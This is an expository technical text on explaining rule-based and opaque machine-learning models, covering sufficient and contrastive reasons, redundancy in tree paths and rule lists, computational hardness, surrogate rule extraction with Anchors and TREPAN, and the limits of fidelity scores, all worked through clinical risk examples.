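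In words, if the inputs in $X$ keep this patient's values, the label stays the same whatever the other inputs are. The reason is irreducible if it stops being sufficient as soon as one drops any input from it. (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call an irreducible sufficient reason an abductive explanation.)

People also ask why the model did not give a different answer. A set $Y$ of inputs is a contrastive reason if changing only the inputs in $Y$ can change the label:

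$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c .$$

Patient A is 72, breathes 28 times a minute, and has a saturation of 89 and a lactate of 2. A matches R1, so the rules predict high risk. Everyone with that breathing rate and saturation matches R1, and none of them can match R3, the only low-risk rule, because it requires a breathing rate below 20. Breathing rate and saturation are therefore a sufficient reason for the prediction, whatever the patient's age and lactate and whatever the tie-break. The reason is also irreducible, because neither value is sufficient alone. If A's saturation were 97, or if A breathed 22 times a minute, no rule would match and the default would make A low risk. Changing either input alone can therefore change the prediction, which makes each one a contrastive reason.

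The two kinds of reason determine each other. A sufficient reason must share at least one input with every contrastive reason, since otherwise the label could change while every value in the sufficient reason stayed the same. The irreducible sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of inputs that overlap every contrastive reason, and the irreducible contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every sufficient reason.

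### When the matching rule does not settle the answer

A 72-year-old with a breathing rate of 18, a saturation of 97 and a lactate of 4.5 matches only R2, so the label is high risk. A 40-year-old with the same values matches both R2 and R3, so the label depends on the tie-break. If the tie-break selects R2, the lactate alone is sufficient for the high-risk label. If it selects R3, the younger patient is low risk, and the correct reason for the older patient's label is lactate together with age, even though R2 has no condition on age. A reader therefore needs to know the tie-break, as well as the text of R2, to tell which reason is correct.

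With R3 preferred, age alone is a contrastive reason for the 72-year-old. Patients can't change their age, but a clinician would want to know that the model does not account for a high lactate in young patients who breathe slowly.

A rule can also include a condition that makes no difference. Suppose that the tie-break prefers R2, and consider a 30-year-old with a breathing rate of 14, a saturation of 97 and a lactate of 1. R3 matches because the patient is under 50 and breathes fewer than 20 times a minute. Age and breathing rate are not sufficient for the prediction, since R2 would apply if lactate were higher. Adding lactate makes them sufficient, but age is then unnecessary, because an older patient with the same breathing rate and lactate would be low risk by default. The irreducible reasons are breathing rate with lactate, and saturation with lactate.

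Patient C, who matches no rule, is low risk for the same two reasons. An explanation of a default answer for one patient only needs to give one condition the patient fails in each rule whose label differs from the default. This is much shorter than negating every rule in full.

Siala and colleagues give a test for when a reader can rely on the matching rule. If no rule with a different label can match at the same time, the rule's conditions are a sufficient reason. If none of those conditions is redundant, the reason is also irreducible. R1 passes both tests. But the redundancy test has to count the default as a rule for its own label. For example, adding "lactate below 4" to R3 would end R3's conflict with R2 and make R3's conditions sufficient, but the age condition would still be redundant because of the default.

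Siala and colleagues also let the user state which inputs are impossible. For example, a rule for pregnant patients and a rule for patients over 80 can conflict in theory, but no real patient should match both. Ruling out such combinations makes more rules sufficient, as long as the records are correct. A typing error in the age field could still produce a record that matches both rules.

### A rule list in which the match misleads

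The order of a rule list settles every conflict, so the model always has exactly one answer. The conditions of the matching rule can still fail to be a sufficient reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give this example, in which every input is 0 or 1:

1. If $x_1=1$ and $x_3=1$, then 1.
2. Else if $x_2=1$ and $x_4=1$ and $x_6=1$, then 0.
3. Else if $x_1=0$ and $x_3=1$, then 1.
4. Else if $x_4=1$ and $x_6=1$, then 0.
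5. Else if $x_1=0$ and $x_3=0$, then 1.
6. Else if $x_6=1$, then 0.
7. Else 1.

Let the inputs $x_1$ to $x_6$ be 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The first match is rule 2, which requires $x_2=1$, $x_4=1$ and $x_6=1$, so the answer is 0. These conditions don't guarantee the answer on their own, because if $x_1$ and $x_3$ both changed to 1, rule 1 would match first and the answer would be 1.

Adding $x_3=0$ solves this, because it blocks rule 1. It also makes $x_2$ unnecessary. If $x_2$ were 0, rule 2 would not match, nor would rule 3, which needs $x_3=1$, and rule 4 would still give 0. The correct reason is therefore $x_3=0$, $x_4=1$ and $x_6=1$, which adds $x_3$ to the inputs rule 2 tests and drops $x_2$.

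This is the reason Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give, but there is a second irreducible one. Since $x_1=0$ also blocks rule 1, the values $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$, $x_4=1$ and $x_6=1$ are sufficient too. Here $x_2$ is necessary, because rule 3 would give the answer if $x_2=0$ and $x_3=1$. There are no other irreducible reasons, because the contrastive reasons are $\{x_4\}$, $\{x_6\}$, $\{x_1,x_3\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3\}$, and only $\{x_3,x_4,x_6\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2,x_4,x_6\}$ are minimal sets that share an input with each of them. The second reason has four values and the first has three, so an irreducible reason is not always the shortest one.

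A careful reader would probably find the longer reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a method that people can follow by hand. The reader starts with the conditions of the matching rule, then goes through each earlier rule with a different label and adds the first condition that fails for this case. The result is always sufficient because it blocks every earlier rule that could change the answer. In this example it consists of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$. To find the shorter reason, the reader would have to notice that rule 4 gives the same answer as rule 2. Rules below the match can therefore affect which inputs were necessary for the prediction, even though they aren't used to compute it.

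### Where a decision set has no single answer

Every input so far has had exactly one label, but the rules of a decision set do not ensure this by themselves. In tests by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the default or the tie-break decided up to 22% of cases. On the medical data, 13% of patients matched no rule, and the reported overlap was 0.09.

Lakkaraju and colleagues define that overlap figure as the share of patients who match both rules in a pair, averaged over all pairs of rules. Their medical decision set had 12 rules, or 66 pairs, so by this definition the average patient would have matched both rules in about six pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the default and tie-break together deciding at most 22% of cases. The figure is more likely the share of patients who matched two or more rules, since 13% and 9% add up to 22%.

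These rates also understate how often the matching rule is an incorrect explanation. The 72-year-old with a lactate of 4.5 matches only R2, so the prediction uses neither the default nor the tie-break. But if the tie-break ranks R3 above R2, R2 is still not a sufficient reason for the prediction, because another patient with the same lactate could match both rules and get R3's prediction. Finding all such cases requires checking every possible input, and the overlap penalty covers only the training patients.

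Later learners have not fully solved this. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev wrote in 2023 that they knew of no method that guaranteed both an answer for every input and no conflicts between rules. An earlier method could prevent conflicts but could leave some inputs without an answer. The optimal learner in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* requires correct answers only on training examples, so its rules can conflict on other inputs. Antony and colleagues leave the user to choose the default answer when no rule applies and the tie-break when rules conflict. Siala and colleagues found that, in rule sets from Boomer, a tool that combines many rules into one prediction, 99% of the pairs of rules with different labels could overlap. Boomer relies on this overlap for its accuracy, so no single rule is meant to explain an answer.

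The method in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* comes closest, because it gives every input one well-defined probability. During training, it records how many patients of each class matched each combination of rules, so it can pool the right groups even for a new patient whose combination never occurred in training. It keeps a separate estimate for patients who match no rule. But when a patient matches several rules, any one of them explains the pooled probability roughly faithfully only if the others give similar probabilities.

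A hospital can also get a single answer for every input by building a default and a strict ranking of the rules into the software. Exact reasons are then well defined, but readers need to know the ranking.

### Conditions that make no difference

A decision tree has no conflicts or gaps, and the conditions on a patient's path are always a sufficient reason for the prediction. But paths often contain unnecessary conditions. In the tree version of the three-rule example, which tests lactate first, patient A's path is "lactate below 4, breathing rate at least 25, saturation below 92". The lactate condition is unnecessary because A would still be high risk with a higher lactate. It may also mislead a clinician into thinking that A's low lactate contributed to the high risk.

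A path in a decision tree can be longer than necessary by any amount. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) describes a model that answers 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1, and so on through the pairs. Suppose there are 20 inputs, the last pair is 1, 1 and every other pair is 1, 0. The last two inputs settle the answer, but the tree's path for this case tests all 20. Deleting nodes from the tree cannot fix this, because every node is needed for some other case. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that trees without such redundancy can represent only a very restricted class of functions.

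To find out how common the problem is, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tested trees and rule lists learned from public datasets. They used two tree learners, ITI and Interpretable AI, and learned the rule lists with CN2. For every case, they began with the explanation that a reader could get by hand, which was the path in a tree or the result of the recipe in a rule list. Software then removed inputs for as long as the remaining ones were still sufficient. If the original explanation has $|X|$ inputs and the reduced one has $|X'|$, the redundancy is

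$$100\% \cdot \frac{|X| - |X'|}{|X|} .$$

For the 30-year-old from earlier, with the rules in the order R1, R2, R3, the recipe gives age, breathing rate and lactate. Age is unnecessary, so the redundancy is one third.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev then averaged the redundancy over all the cases in each dataset. On the worst datasets, this average reached about 50% for the rule lists, about 60% for the trees from Interpretable AI, and more than that for ITI's trees. On many datasets at least some explanations had no redundancy, although for some cases 80% or more of the conditions were unnecessary. They also examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease and found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one of its longest paths were redundant.

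The redundancy measurements don't show whether a different reason would be shorter. In the six-input list, the recipe's reason has four inputs and a redundancy of 0%, even though another reason has only three. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that redundancy would be higher if they compared each explanation with the shortest reason.

How a tree is learned also affects how many redundant conditions it contains. Siala and colleagues looked for conditions that could be deleted from a tree's paths without changing which inputs get which label. They found some in all 175 classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular toolkit, for which the analysis finished within an hour. On average, about a third of the conditions in these trees were redundant. Interpretable AI searches for an optimal tree instead of building one greedily, and among its trees that had any redundancy, the average was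 10%.

Neither decision sets nor rule lists always give shorter explanations. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares explanation sizes for the two formats. Decision sets gave shorter explanations among models that fit the training data perfectly, but rule lists did among smaller models that allow some errors. Clinical models are usually of this second kind.

### Why it can be hard to tell what would change an answer

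A patient may ask whether any change in the inputs could have led to a different prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that for rule lists, even this yes-or-no question is NP-complete. A proposed change is easy to check by running the list on the new inputs, but finding a change that works, or showing that none exists, can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The reason is that rule lists can encode logic puzzles. In the satisfiability problem, one receives a collection of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" and must find values that make all of them true. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, show how to turn such a puzzle into a rule list:

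1. For each clause, write a rule that matches exactly when the clause is false, and let it answer 0. The clause above becomes "if not $a$ and not $b$ and $c$, then 0".
2. Let the default answer be 1.

The list outputs 1 only if no rule matches, which means that every clause is true. An input that makes one clause false gives 0, and changing that input can produce a 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly determine whether such a change exists for every rule list would also quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows a method that does.

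The order of the rules doesn't matter here because they all have the same label, so a decision set with the same rules and default would be just as hard. Trees are much easier because each reachable leaf is the end of one explicit path, and it is enough to look for one with a different label.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that no algorithm can quickly find an irreducible sufficient reason for every rule list or every decision set unless all NP problems have fast solutions. For trees, Izza and colleagues give an algorithm that is always fast. Exact reasons can therefore be harder to compute for decision sets than for trees, even though decision sets are easier to read one rule at a time.

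For a real clinical model, it is usually trivial to determine whether a different prediction is possible, because any training patient with a different label shows that it is. A clinician is more likely to want a small change that would matter for this patient. Confirming that no smaller change would work requires ruling out the alternatives, which can make the problem hard again.

### What software can do with explicit rules

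These hardness results describe the worst case, and ordinary rule lists have been far easier to explain. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 lists on 72 datasets, with between 6 and 2,055 rules each. Their software, running on a laptop, found every irreducible sufficient and contrastive reason for every case in under 30 minutes per list. Most cases had only one irreducible sufficient reason. Contrastive reasons averaged at most 2.8 inputs for any list, while sufficient reasons averaged between 1 and 15.8, depending on the list. In the 2023 redundancy experiments, checking one explanation took a small fraction of a second.

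The 2021 experiments treated every input as a category, so a reason might include "lactate is 4.5", which covers only patients with exactly that value. A clinician would rather read "lactate is at least 4". The definitions extend to thresholds, and Siala and colleagues' overlap checks already handle them.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that even models considered interpretable need software to explain them. They call a model comprehensible only if a person can find an irreducible sufficient reason by inspecting it. Readers may not need to meet this demanding standard, because an explanation with one unnecessary condition is still true of every patient it describes. The matching rule also shows a clinician which rule to correct if the answer is wrong, which the irreducible reason does not. In the six-input list, for example, the reason $x_3=0$, $x_4=1$, $x_6=1$ does not correspond to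 any single rule.

An insufficient reason is a more serious problem than a redundant one. "High risk because lactate is at least 4" would be false as a general statement if patient B had the same lactate but were low risk. A redundant reason can also mislead, as the patient A example shows, but the path in that example still guarantees the answer.

Once a hospital has fixed the rules, the default and the tie-break, anyone can recompute an answer and see which rules matched. Before using the model, the hospital can have a solver check every pair of rules with different labels for possible conflicts. A rule with no possible conflicts gives a sufficient reason for every patient whose answer comes from it, including patients unlike any in the training data. For the other rules, software can compute an exact reason for each case, or someone can rewrite the rules. In the three-rule model, adding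 "lactate below 4" to R3 removes the only conflict. B then matches only R2 and is labeled high risk, and all three rules are sufficient as written.

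## Fitting rules to a model that is already trained

A hospital may already rely on a model that predicts well but that nobody can interpret, such as a neural network or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote). Researchers can fit a set of rules, called a surrogate, to the model's predictions, using the same kinds of learning algorithm they use on patient data. A good surrogate reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. Researchers have also applied this method to text models and agents, where there are further difficulties.

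Labels are much easier to get from a trained model than from patients. Researchers have to wait a year to find out whether someone has a stroke within a year, but a trained model can label any record in a fraction of a second, including made-up ones.

### Trees grown on artificial patients

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree grows. If five tests in a row each split the patients in half, a dataset of 1,000 leaves only about 30 patients at the end of each path, too few to choose a sixth test reliably. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s to explain neural networks, avoids this shortage by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the way to a node and getting the network's label for each before choosing the next test. Its tests can also combine several predicates. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes them as "m-of-n"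 conditions. For example, a 2-of-3 test could require at least two of fast breathing, low saturation and high lactate.

Bastani, Bastani and Kim developed a later version in *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics* and proved a result about its accuracy.

1. Fit a probability distribution to the real patients' records, so that a computer can draw artificial patients who resemble them.
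2. Start with a tree of one leaf, labelled with the model's most common answer.
3. For each leaf, draw artificial patients who would reach it (1,000 in their experiment), get the model's labels, and find the single test that best separates those labels.
4. Split the leaf where the best test helps most, and repeat until the tree reaches its size limit.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of artificial patients per leaf grows, the tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data. More sampling therefore removes the errors that come from having too few cases, but not those that come from using a small tree to imitate a complicated model. If every input is a yes-or-no question, a tree that tests all of them can match any model exactly, but with 20 inputs it could need about a million leaves. In the user studies by Bastani and colleagues, people struggled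 with trees that had more than 32 leaves.

Bastani and colleagues used a random forest to predict type 2 diabetes from the records of 578 patients, with 382 inputs each. They measured fidelity as an AUC, with the forest's predictions in place of the true diagnoses. The extracted tree scored 0.94, while an ordinary tree and a rule list scored at most 0.87. They also wanted to compare the extracted tree with a decision set, but the original decision-set software could not handle hundreds of inputs.

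### Decision sets with two levels

That software came from a project to turn decision sets into surrogates. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, introduced a method called BETA, and Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, developed it into MUSE. Both methods produce rules with two levels. An outer condition picks out a group of patients, and inner rules describe the model's behaviour within that group. One part of a BETA explanation of a network that diagnoses depression reads:

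- If age is under 50 and the patient is male:
  - if past depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness, then depression;
  - if past depression but no insomnia and no melancholy, then healthy.

A doctor can also choose the inputs for the outer conditions. For example, choosing exercise and smoking gives separate rules for smokers who exercise, smokers who don't, and so on.

Let $B$ be the opaque model, and let rule $i$ have the outer condition $q_i$, the inner condition $s_i$ and the label $c_i$. Three quantities describe how well a set of rules $R$ fits the model on a set of patients:

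$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{disagreement}(R) &= \sum_i \big|\{x : x \text{ matches } q_i \wedge s_i,\; B(x) \neq c_i\}\big|\\
\text{overlap}(R) &= \sum_{i \neq j} \big|\{x : x \text{ matches both rule } i \text{ and rule } j\}\big|\\
\text{cover}(R) &= \big|\{x : x \text{ matches at least one rule}\}\big|
\end{aligned}
$$

The first is the fidelity term, and the other two measure ambiguity, as in the cases of patients B and C. The learner rewards high cover and penalises the remaining two measures, along with long rules and inputs that appear at both levels. In the 2019 experiments, it could use at most 20 rules, five outer conditions, and seven predicates in either part of a rule.

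Like the 2016 objective, the fidelity term ignores mistakes made by the default label and counts a patient twice if two wrong rules match. The search is guaranteed to reach about 1/5 of the best possible score, which is no more informative than the earlier guarantee of 2/5. By the author's calculation, an empty set of rules again scores close to the maximum when the weights are equal.

The experiments are more informative than the guarantee. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a five-layer neural network on the records of about 33,000 people, each either diagnosed with depression or healthy, and fitted rules to its predictions. In their 2017 paper, BETA agreed with the network on about 85% of people with an average of ten predicates per rule. The 2019 paper reports about 80% for MUSE at the same length. In both papers, the competing methods needed at least 20 predicates per rule to do as well.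 Overlap was between 1% and 2%, and between 95% and 98% of people matched at least one rule. The tuning procedure partly explains both results, because it accepted only settings with at least 95% cover and at most 5% overlap on held-out data.

A rule with ten predicates is hard to keep in mind, and even at that length the surrogate predicted the network's diagnosis incorrectly for 15% to 20% of people. The network also sometimes misdiagnoses people, so a doctor who uses these rules to judge a diagnosis faces two sources of error.

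### Anchors, a rule for one prediction

If a short set of rules cannot describe the whole model well, it may still be possible to describe the model's behaviour around one patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that matches the patient and that nearly always comes with the same prediction. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the patient, and $D(\cdot \mid A)$ a distribution of altered records that all satisfy rule $A$. The rule is an anchor if

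$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big] \ge \tau ,$$

where Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 95%. For data in tables, they create the altered records by keeping the values that the rule tests and copying the rest from another real record.

A sufficient reason must hold for every possible input, whereas an anchor has to hold only for most records drawn from $D$. In the three-rule model with R3 preferred to R2, "lactate at least 4" is not a sufficient reason for the 72-year-old's label, because patients under 50 who breathe slowly are exceptions. But if such patients make up 3% of those with a high lactate, the rule has a precision of 97% and counts as an anchor. On a ward for young adults, where they might make up 40%, the same rule for the same model would have a precision of 60%.

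Nobody can compute the precision exactly without running the model on every record that $D$ can produce, so the algorithm estimates it from samples:

1. Start with an empty rule, which matches everyone.
2. Extend each rule under consideration by one predicate that is true of the patient.
3. Draw altered records for each candidate and run the model on them, taking most samples where it is still unclear which candidates are best.
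4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision, and return to step 2.
5. Among the rules whose precision is above 95% with enough statistical confidence, return the one that applies to the most cases.

The precision is guaranteed to reach the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is 5% in their settings. Unlike the guarantees of BETA and MUSE, this one is real, but it covers only one rule and one way of altering records.

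Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on data about income, rearrest and loan repayment, with three kinds of model for each. Average precision on new cases ranged from 93% to 99.7%, and was slightly below the 95% target for two of the three rearrest models. The average anchor applied to between 1% and 29% of new cases. A collection of anchors can serve as a rough global explanation. For one of the rearrest models, ten well-chosen anchors together applied to about half of the cases. As with decision sets, two anchors with different predictions can match the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to be rare and recommend alerting the user when it happens.

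Anchors are least helpful for borderline predictions. The model predicted a 57% chance that one person in the income data earned more than $50,000 a year. The anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including country, race, occupation and education, so it applied to almost nobody else. A reader can still learn from it that nearly any change could reverse the prediction.

### What a fidelity score can miss

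All these methods test a surrogate by comparing its answers with the model's on a sample of cases. The calculations in this part are the author's own and show how much one can conclude from such a sample.

Suppose a surrogate and a model agree on all of 1,000 randomly chosen patients. If they disagree on a share $p$ of all patients, the chance of seeing no disagreement in the sample is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. One can therefore be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is at most about 0.3%, provided that future patients come from the same population. At that rate, a hospital with 100,000 admissions a year could still have 300 patients for whom the surrogate and the model disagree.

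Rare behaviour is much harder to catch. Suppose the model gives absurd predictions when someone enters a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, and this happens once in 10,000 records. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 records contains no such case is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. The sample would need about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, one disagreement in 30,000 would barely change the fidelity score, so someone would have to look at the individual case to notice the problem.

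Fidelity can also be high because the model usually gives the same answer. If a model flags 5% of patients as high risk, a surrogate that never flags anyone agrees with it 95% of the time but is useless for understanding why the model flags people. If the depression network labelled 15% of people as depressed, a surrogate that labelled everyone healthy would match BETA's 85%. Reporting agreement separately for flagged and unflagged patients shows the problem, since a surrogate that never flags anyone would score 0% on the flagged patients. The AUC that Bastani and colleagues use also shows it, because a constant answer scores only 0.5. State and colleagues describe a measure that gives the fidelity at each leaf of a surrogate tree, so a user can see which of its rules are unreliable.

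None of these measures shows whether the surrogate uses the same inputs as the model. For example, blood levels of creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 100 have raised creatinine, 100 have raised urea, and 95 have both. If the model flags raised creatinine and the surrogate flags raised urea, they disagree about only ten patients, so fidelity is 99%. The surrogate also flags 95 of the 100 patients that the model flags, but it gives the wrong reason for all 95. Its predictions can be wrong too, because dehydration can raise urea while creatinine stays normal, and the surrogate would then flag a patient that the model does not.

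Rudin argues that a well-known public dispute involved such a mix-up. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the fit even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to depend nonlinearly on its inputs, so race could improve a linear fit merely because it correlates with those inputs. COMPAS is secret, so outsiders can't inspect it to settle the matter. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

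In the kidney example, raising urea while keeping creatinine fixed would expose the surrogate's mistake, and methods that generate artificial patients can include such cases. But the more freely these methods combine values, the more impossible patients they create, and if the surrogate uses some of its few rules on them, it has fewer left for real patients. A researcher has to decide whether the surrogate should match the model for the patients the model will be used on, or for changes in values that reveal how the model works, and one fidelity score cannot measure both.

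### Checking every input instead of a sample

For explicit rules, a solver can check every possible input and prove that a reason is sufficient. Doing the same for any model would solve many of these problems. Complexity theorists have studied how much harder this is for other classes of model.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, linear models and neural networks on questions about single predictions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) adds questions about all predictions at once. In both papers, every input is a yes-or-no value and the networks are multilayer perceptrons, a basic type in which each layer feeds the next. In the table, "fast" means that the time to answer a question grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size.

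| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs fix this patient's label? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes it? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes every patient's label? | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

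A coNP-complete question is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. One counterexample shows that a set of inputs does not fix the label, but confirming that it does requires ruling out every counterexample. Finding the smallest such set for a network is harder still, because there are very many candidate sets and each needs this check. This is roughly what $\Sigma_2^p$-complete means. Barceló and colleagues also show, under a standard type of assumption and for a restricted class of networks, that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

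Surprisingly, for trees and networks, the global question in the last row is easier than the local one in the second row. Bassan and colleagues trace this to the result that a model has only one irreducible set of inputs that fixes all its predictions, while a single prediction can have exponentially many irreducible sufficient reasons. This set is the list of inputs that the model uses at all. In the three-rule model with R2 ranked above R3, it consists of breathing rate, saturation and lactate. Age drops out because R3 only gives patients the label that they would get by default. Such a list is useful for checking that a model ignores race, for example, but it leaves out how the inputs affect the answer, which people usually want from a global explanation.

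Neither paper covers decision sets or rule lists. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) cover both in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, along with trees and ensembles in which many such models vote. Their global explanations are closer to rules, since each is a combination of input values that guarantees or rules out a certain label for every patient who has that combination. They confirm that some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets than for trees, and examine whether computing an explanation becomes easier when it is small. For decision sets and rule lists, finding a small change to the inputs that alters the label probably stays hard, in the sense that each extra input allowed in the change multiplies the work. This may be tolerable in practice, since a computer can try all 161,700 ways to change exactly three of 100 yes-or-no inputs in moments.

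Finding exact answers is no easier when exceptions are allowed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) recounts a 2021 result about sufficient reasons that need to hold only with a given probability, which are closely related to anchors. Finding them is even harder than an NP-complete problem for models that consist of a list of clauses, all of which must be true. A decision set whose rules all have the same label can express any such model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) shows that explanations of what would change a prediction are often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate.

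These results describe the worst case, and some networks may be easy to explain, as ordinary rule lists are. Barceló and colleagues stress that they do not offer the definitive notion of interpretability, which most people define by what humans understand. The results also do not cover the networks behind large language models. But several of the hardness proofs rely only on a network's ability to imitate any logical circuit, so there is little reason to expect exact explanations to become easier to compute for larger and more flexible networks. Sampling is usually the only practical choice for those networks, with the limits already described.

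### Whether to explain opaque models at all

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. One reason is that surrogates make errors. Another is that when data come as a table of meaningful inputs, Rudin writes, complex and simple models usually perform about equally well once the data are carefully prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results improved performance by more than that, because it helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

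Opaque models also cause practical problems that no surrogate solves. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it separately. They would see this omission if they could read the model, but with only a score, they may not know about it and cannot tell how much to adjust. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin points out that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all forms will have at least one. If an opaque model with a surrogate fails, engineers have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

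Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Companies can profit from a secret model even when a simpler one would do, so without such a rule they have little reason to look for the simpler one.

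For tables of clinical data, the available comparisons mostly favour Rudin. Bastani and colleagues argue that readable models are sometimes less accurate, citing their diabetes data, where the random forest had an AUC of 0.84 and the best readable model, a rule list, had 0.80. This evidence is thin because they tested on 30% of 578 patients, about 12% of whom had diabetes, so the comparison depends on roughly 20 people with the disease. By a standard formula, the margin of error for each AUC is larger than the difference between them. In the much larger stroke dataset, the random forest was ahead of a single rule list by less than 0.02.

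The case for using surrogates to find faults is stronger. Bastani and colleagues showed their extracted tree to three physicians, who noticed that patients over 50 with high cholesterol were mostly high risk, but that some became low risk if they also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or blood in the urine, or took an arthritis drug. None of these protects against diabetes. The physicians suggested that patients with more diagnoses see doctors more often and so get more advice on preventing diabetes. Bastani and colleagues then looked at 9,370 patients of other healthcare providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was less common in people with one visit in the past year than in people with none, but it became more common again beyond one visit.

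The fault could have harmed patients. The hospital would have used the forest to decide who should receive preventive advice, and the forest would have classed some people as low risk because they had been getting it. A standard ranking of the most influential inputs did not reveal the fault, since none of the inputs in that part of the tree was in the top 40.

This discovery did not require a perfect surrogate, because once the physicians had a suspicion, Bastani and colleagues could check it against patient records. Bastani and colleagues also suggest a much weaker inference, that if experts find nothing wrong with the tree, a hospital can deploy the forest with confidence that it is probably free of serious bias. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000 is unlikely to appear in a tree with a few dozen leaves, and a tree that uses urea in place of creatinine would look sensible to a physician.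 Such a surrogate may even lead people to trust a model that they would reject if they could see how it worked.

Rudin accepts part of this. She describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have revealed the problem. But a readable model would also reveal such faults, without needing a second model to explain it. The rule list that Bastani and colleagues fitted to the forest already contained a similar clue, because its third rule labelled patients low risk if they took a certain arthritis drug. For diabetes risk, the physicians' discovery is a good argument for reading some model, but not for preferring a surrogate to a readable model that a hospital could use directly.

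That choice exists only if a good readable model is available. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that almost no rule-based system suits text or images, because the number of possible inputs is too large. They also criticise global surrogates, much as Rudin does, and instead explain one prediction at a time, stating clearly when the explanation applies.

Rudin is more optimistic, and reports that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The New York data included free-text repair tickets, yet the most accurate models were still sparse ones that used meaningful inputs the team had constructed over many rounds. That approach suits a narrow question, such as which cable will fail next, but it cannot replace a language model that has to summarise any nurse's note or answer any patient's question. Rudin's proposed rule would allow an opaque model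 for such a task, because no readable model performs equally well, but the lack of an alternative would not make a surrogate for the opaque model any more faithful.

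## Extracting rules from the answers of language models

Text has no ready-made columns for rules to test. Before fitting a surrogate to a language model's answers, someone has to choose the predicates, and then a person or a program has to decide whether each one holds for each text.

### Turning text into predicates

Let $q(x)$ list which predicates are true of a text $x$, and let $g$ be the rules, which turn that list into a label. The surrogate is the two combined:

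$$w(x) = g(q(x)).$$

A reader of the printed rules sees $g$ but not $q$. This hardly matters for measurements, because anyone can tell whether a lactate of 4.5 is at least 4. But for text, $q$ may itself be a language model whose workings nobody can read, and a fidelity score tests $q$ and $g$ together.

The simplest predicate is whether a text contains a given word. *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses such predicates in a method called GELPE. The method starts with a local explainer, a tool that scores how much each word influenced a single answer. The highest-scoring words become the predicates, in dictionary form, so that "breathes" and "breathing" count as one. A standard tree learner then fits a decision tree to the model's answers, and every path in the tree becomes a rule. Anyone can check these predicates with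 a text search, but the choice of words depends on the explainer. Agiollo and colleagues compared seven explainers on nine datasets and found large differences in which words were scored as important.

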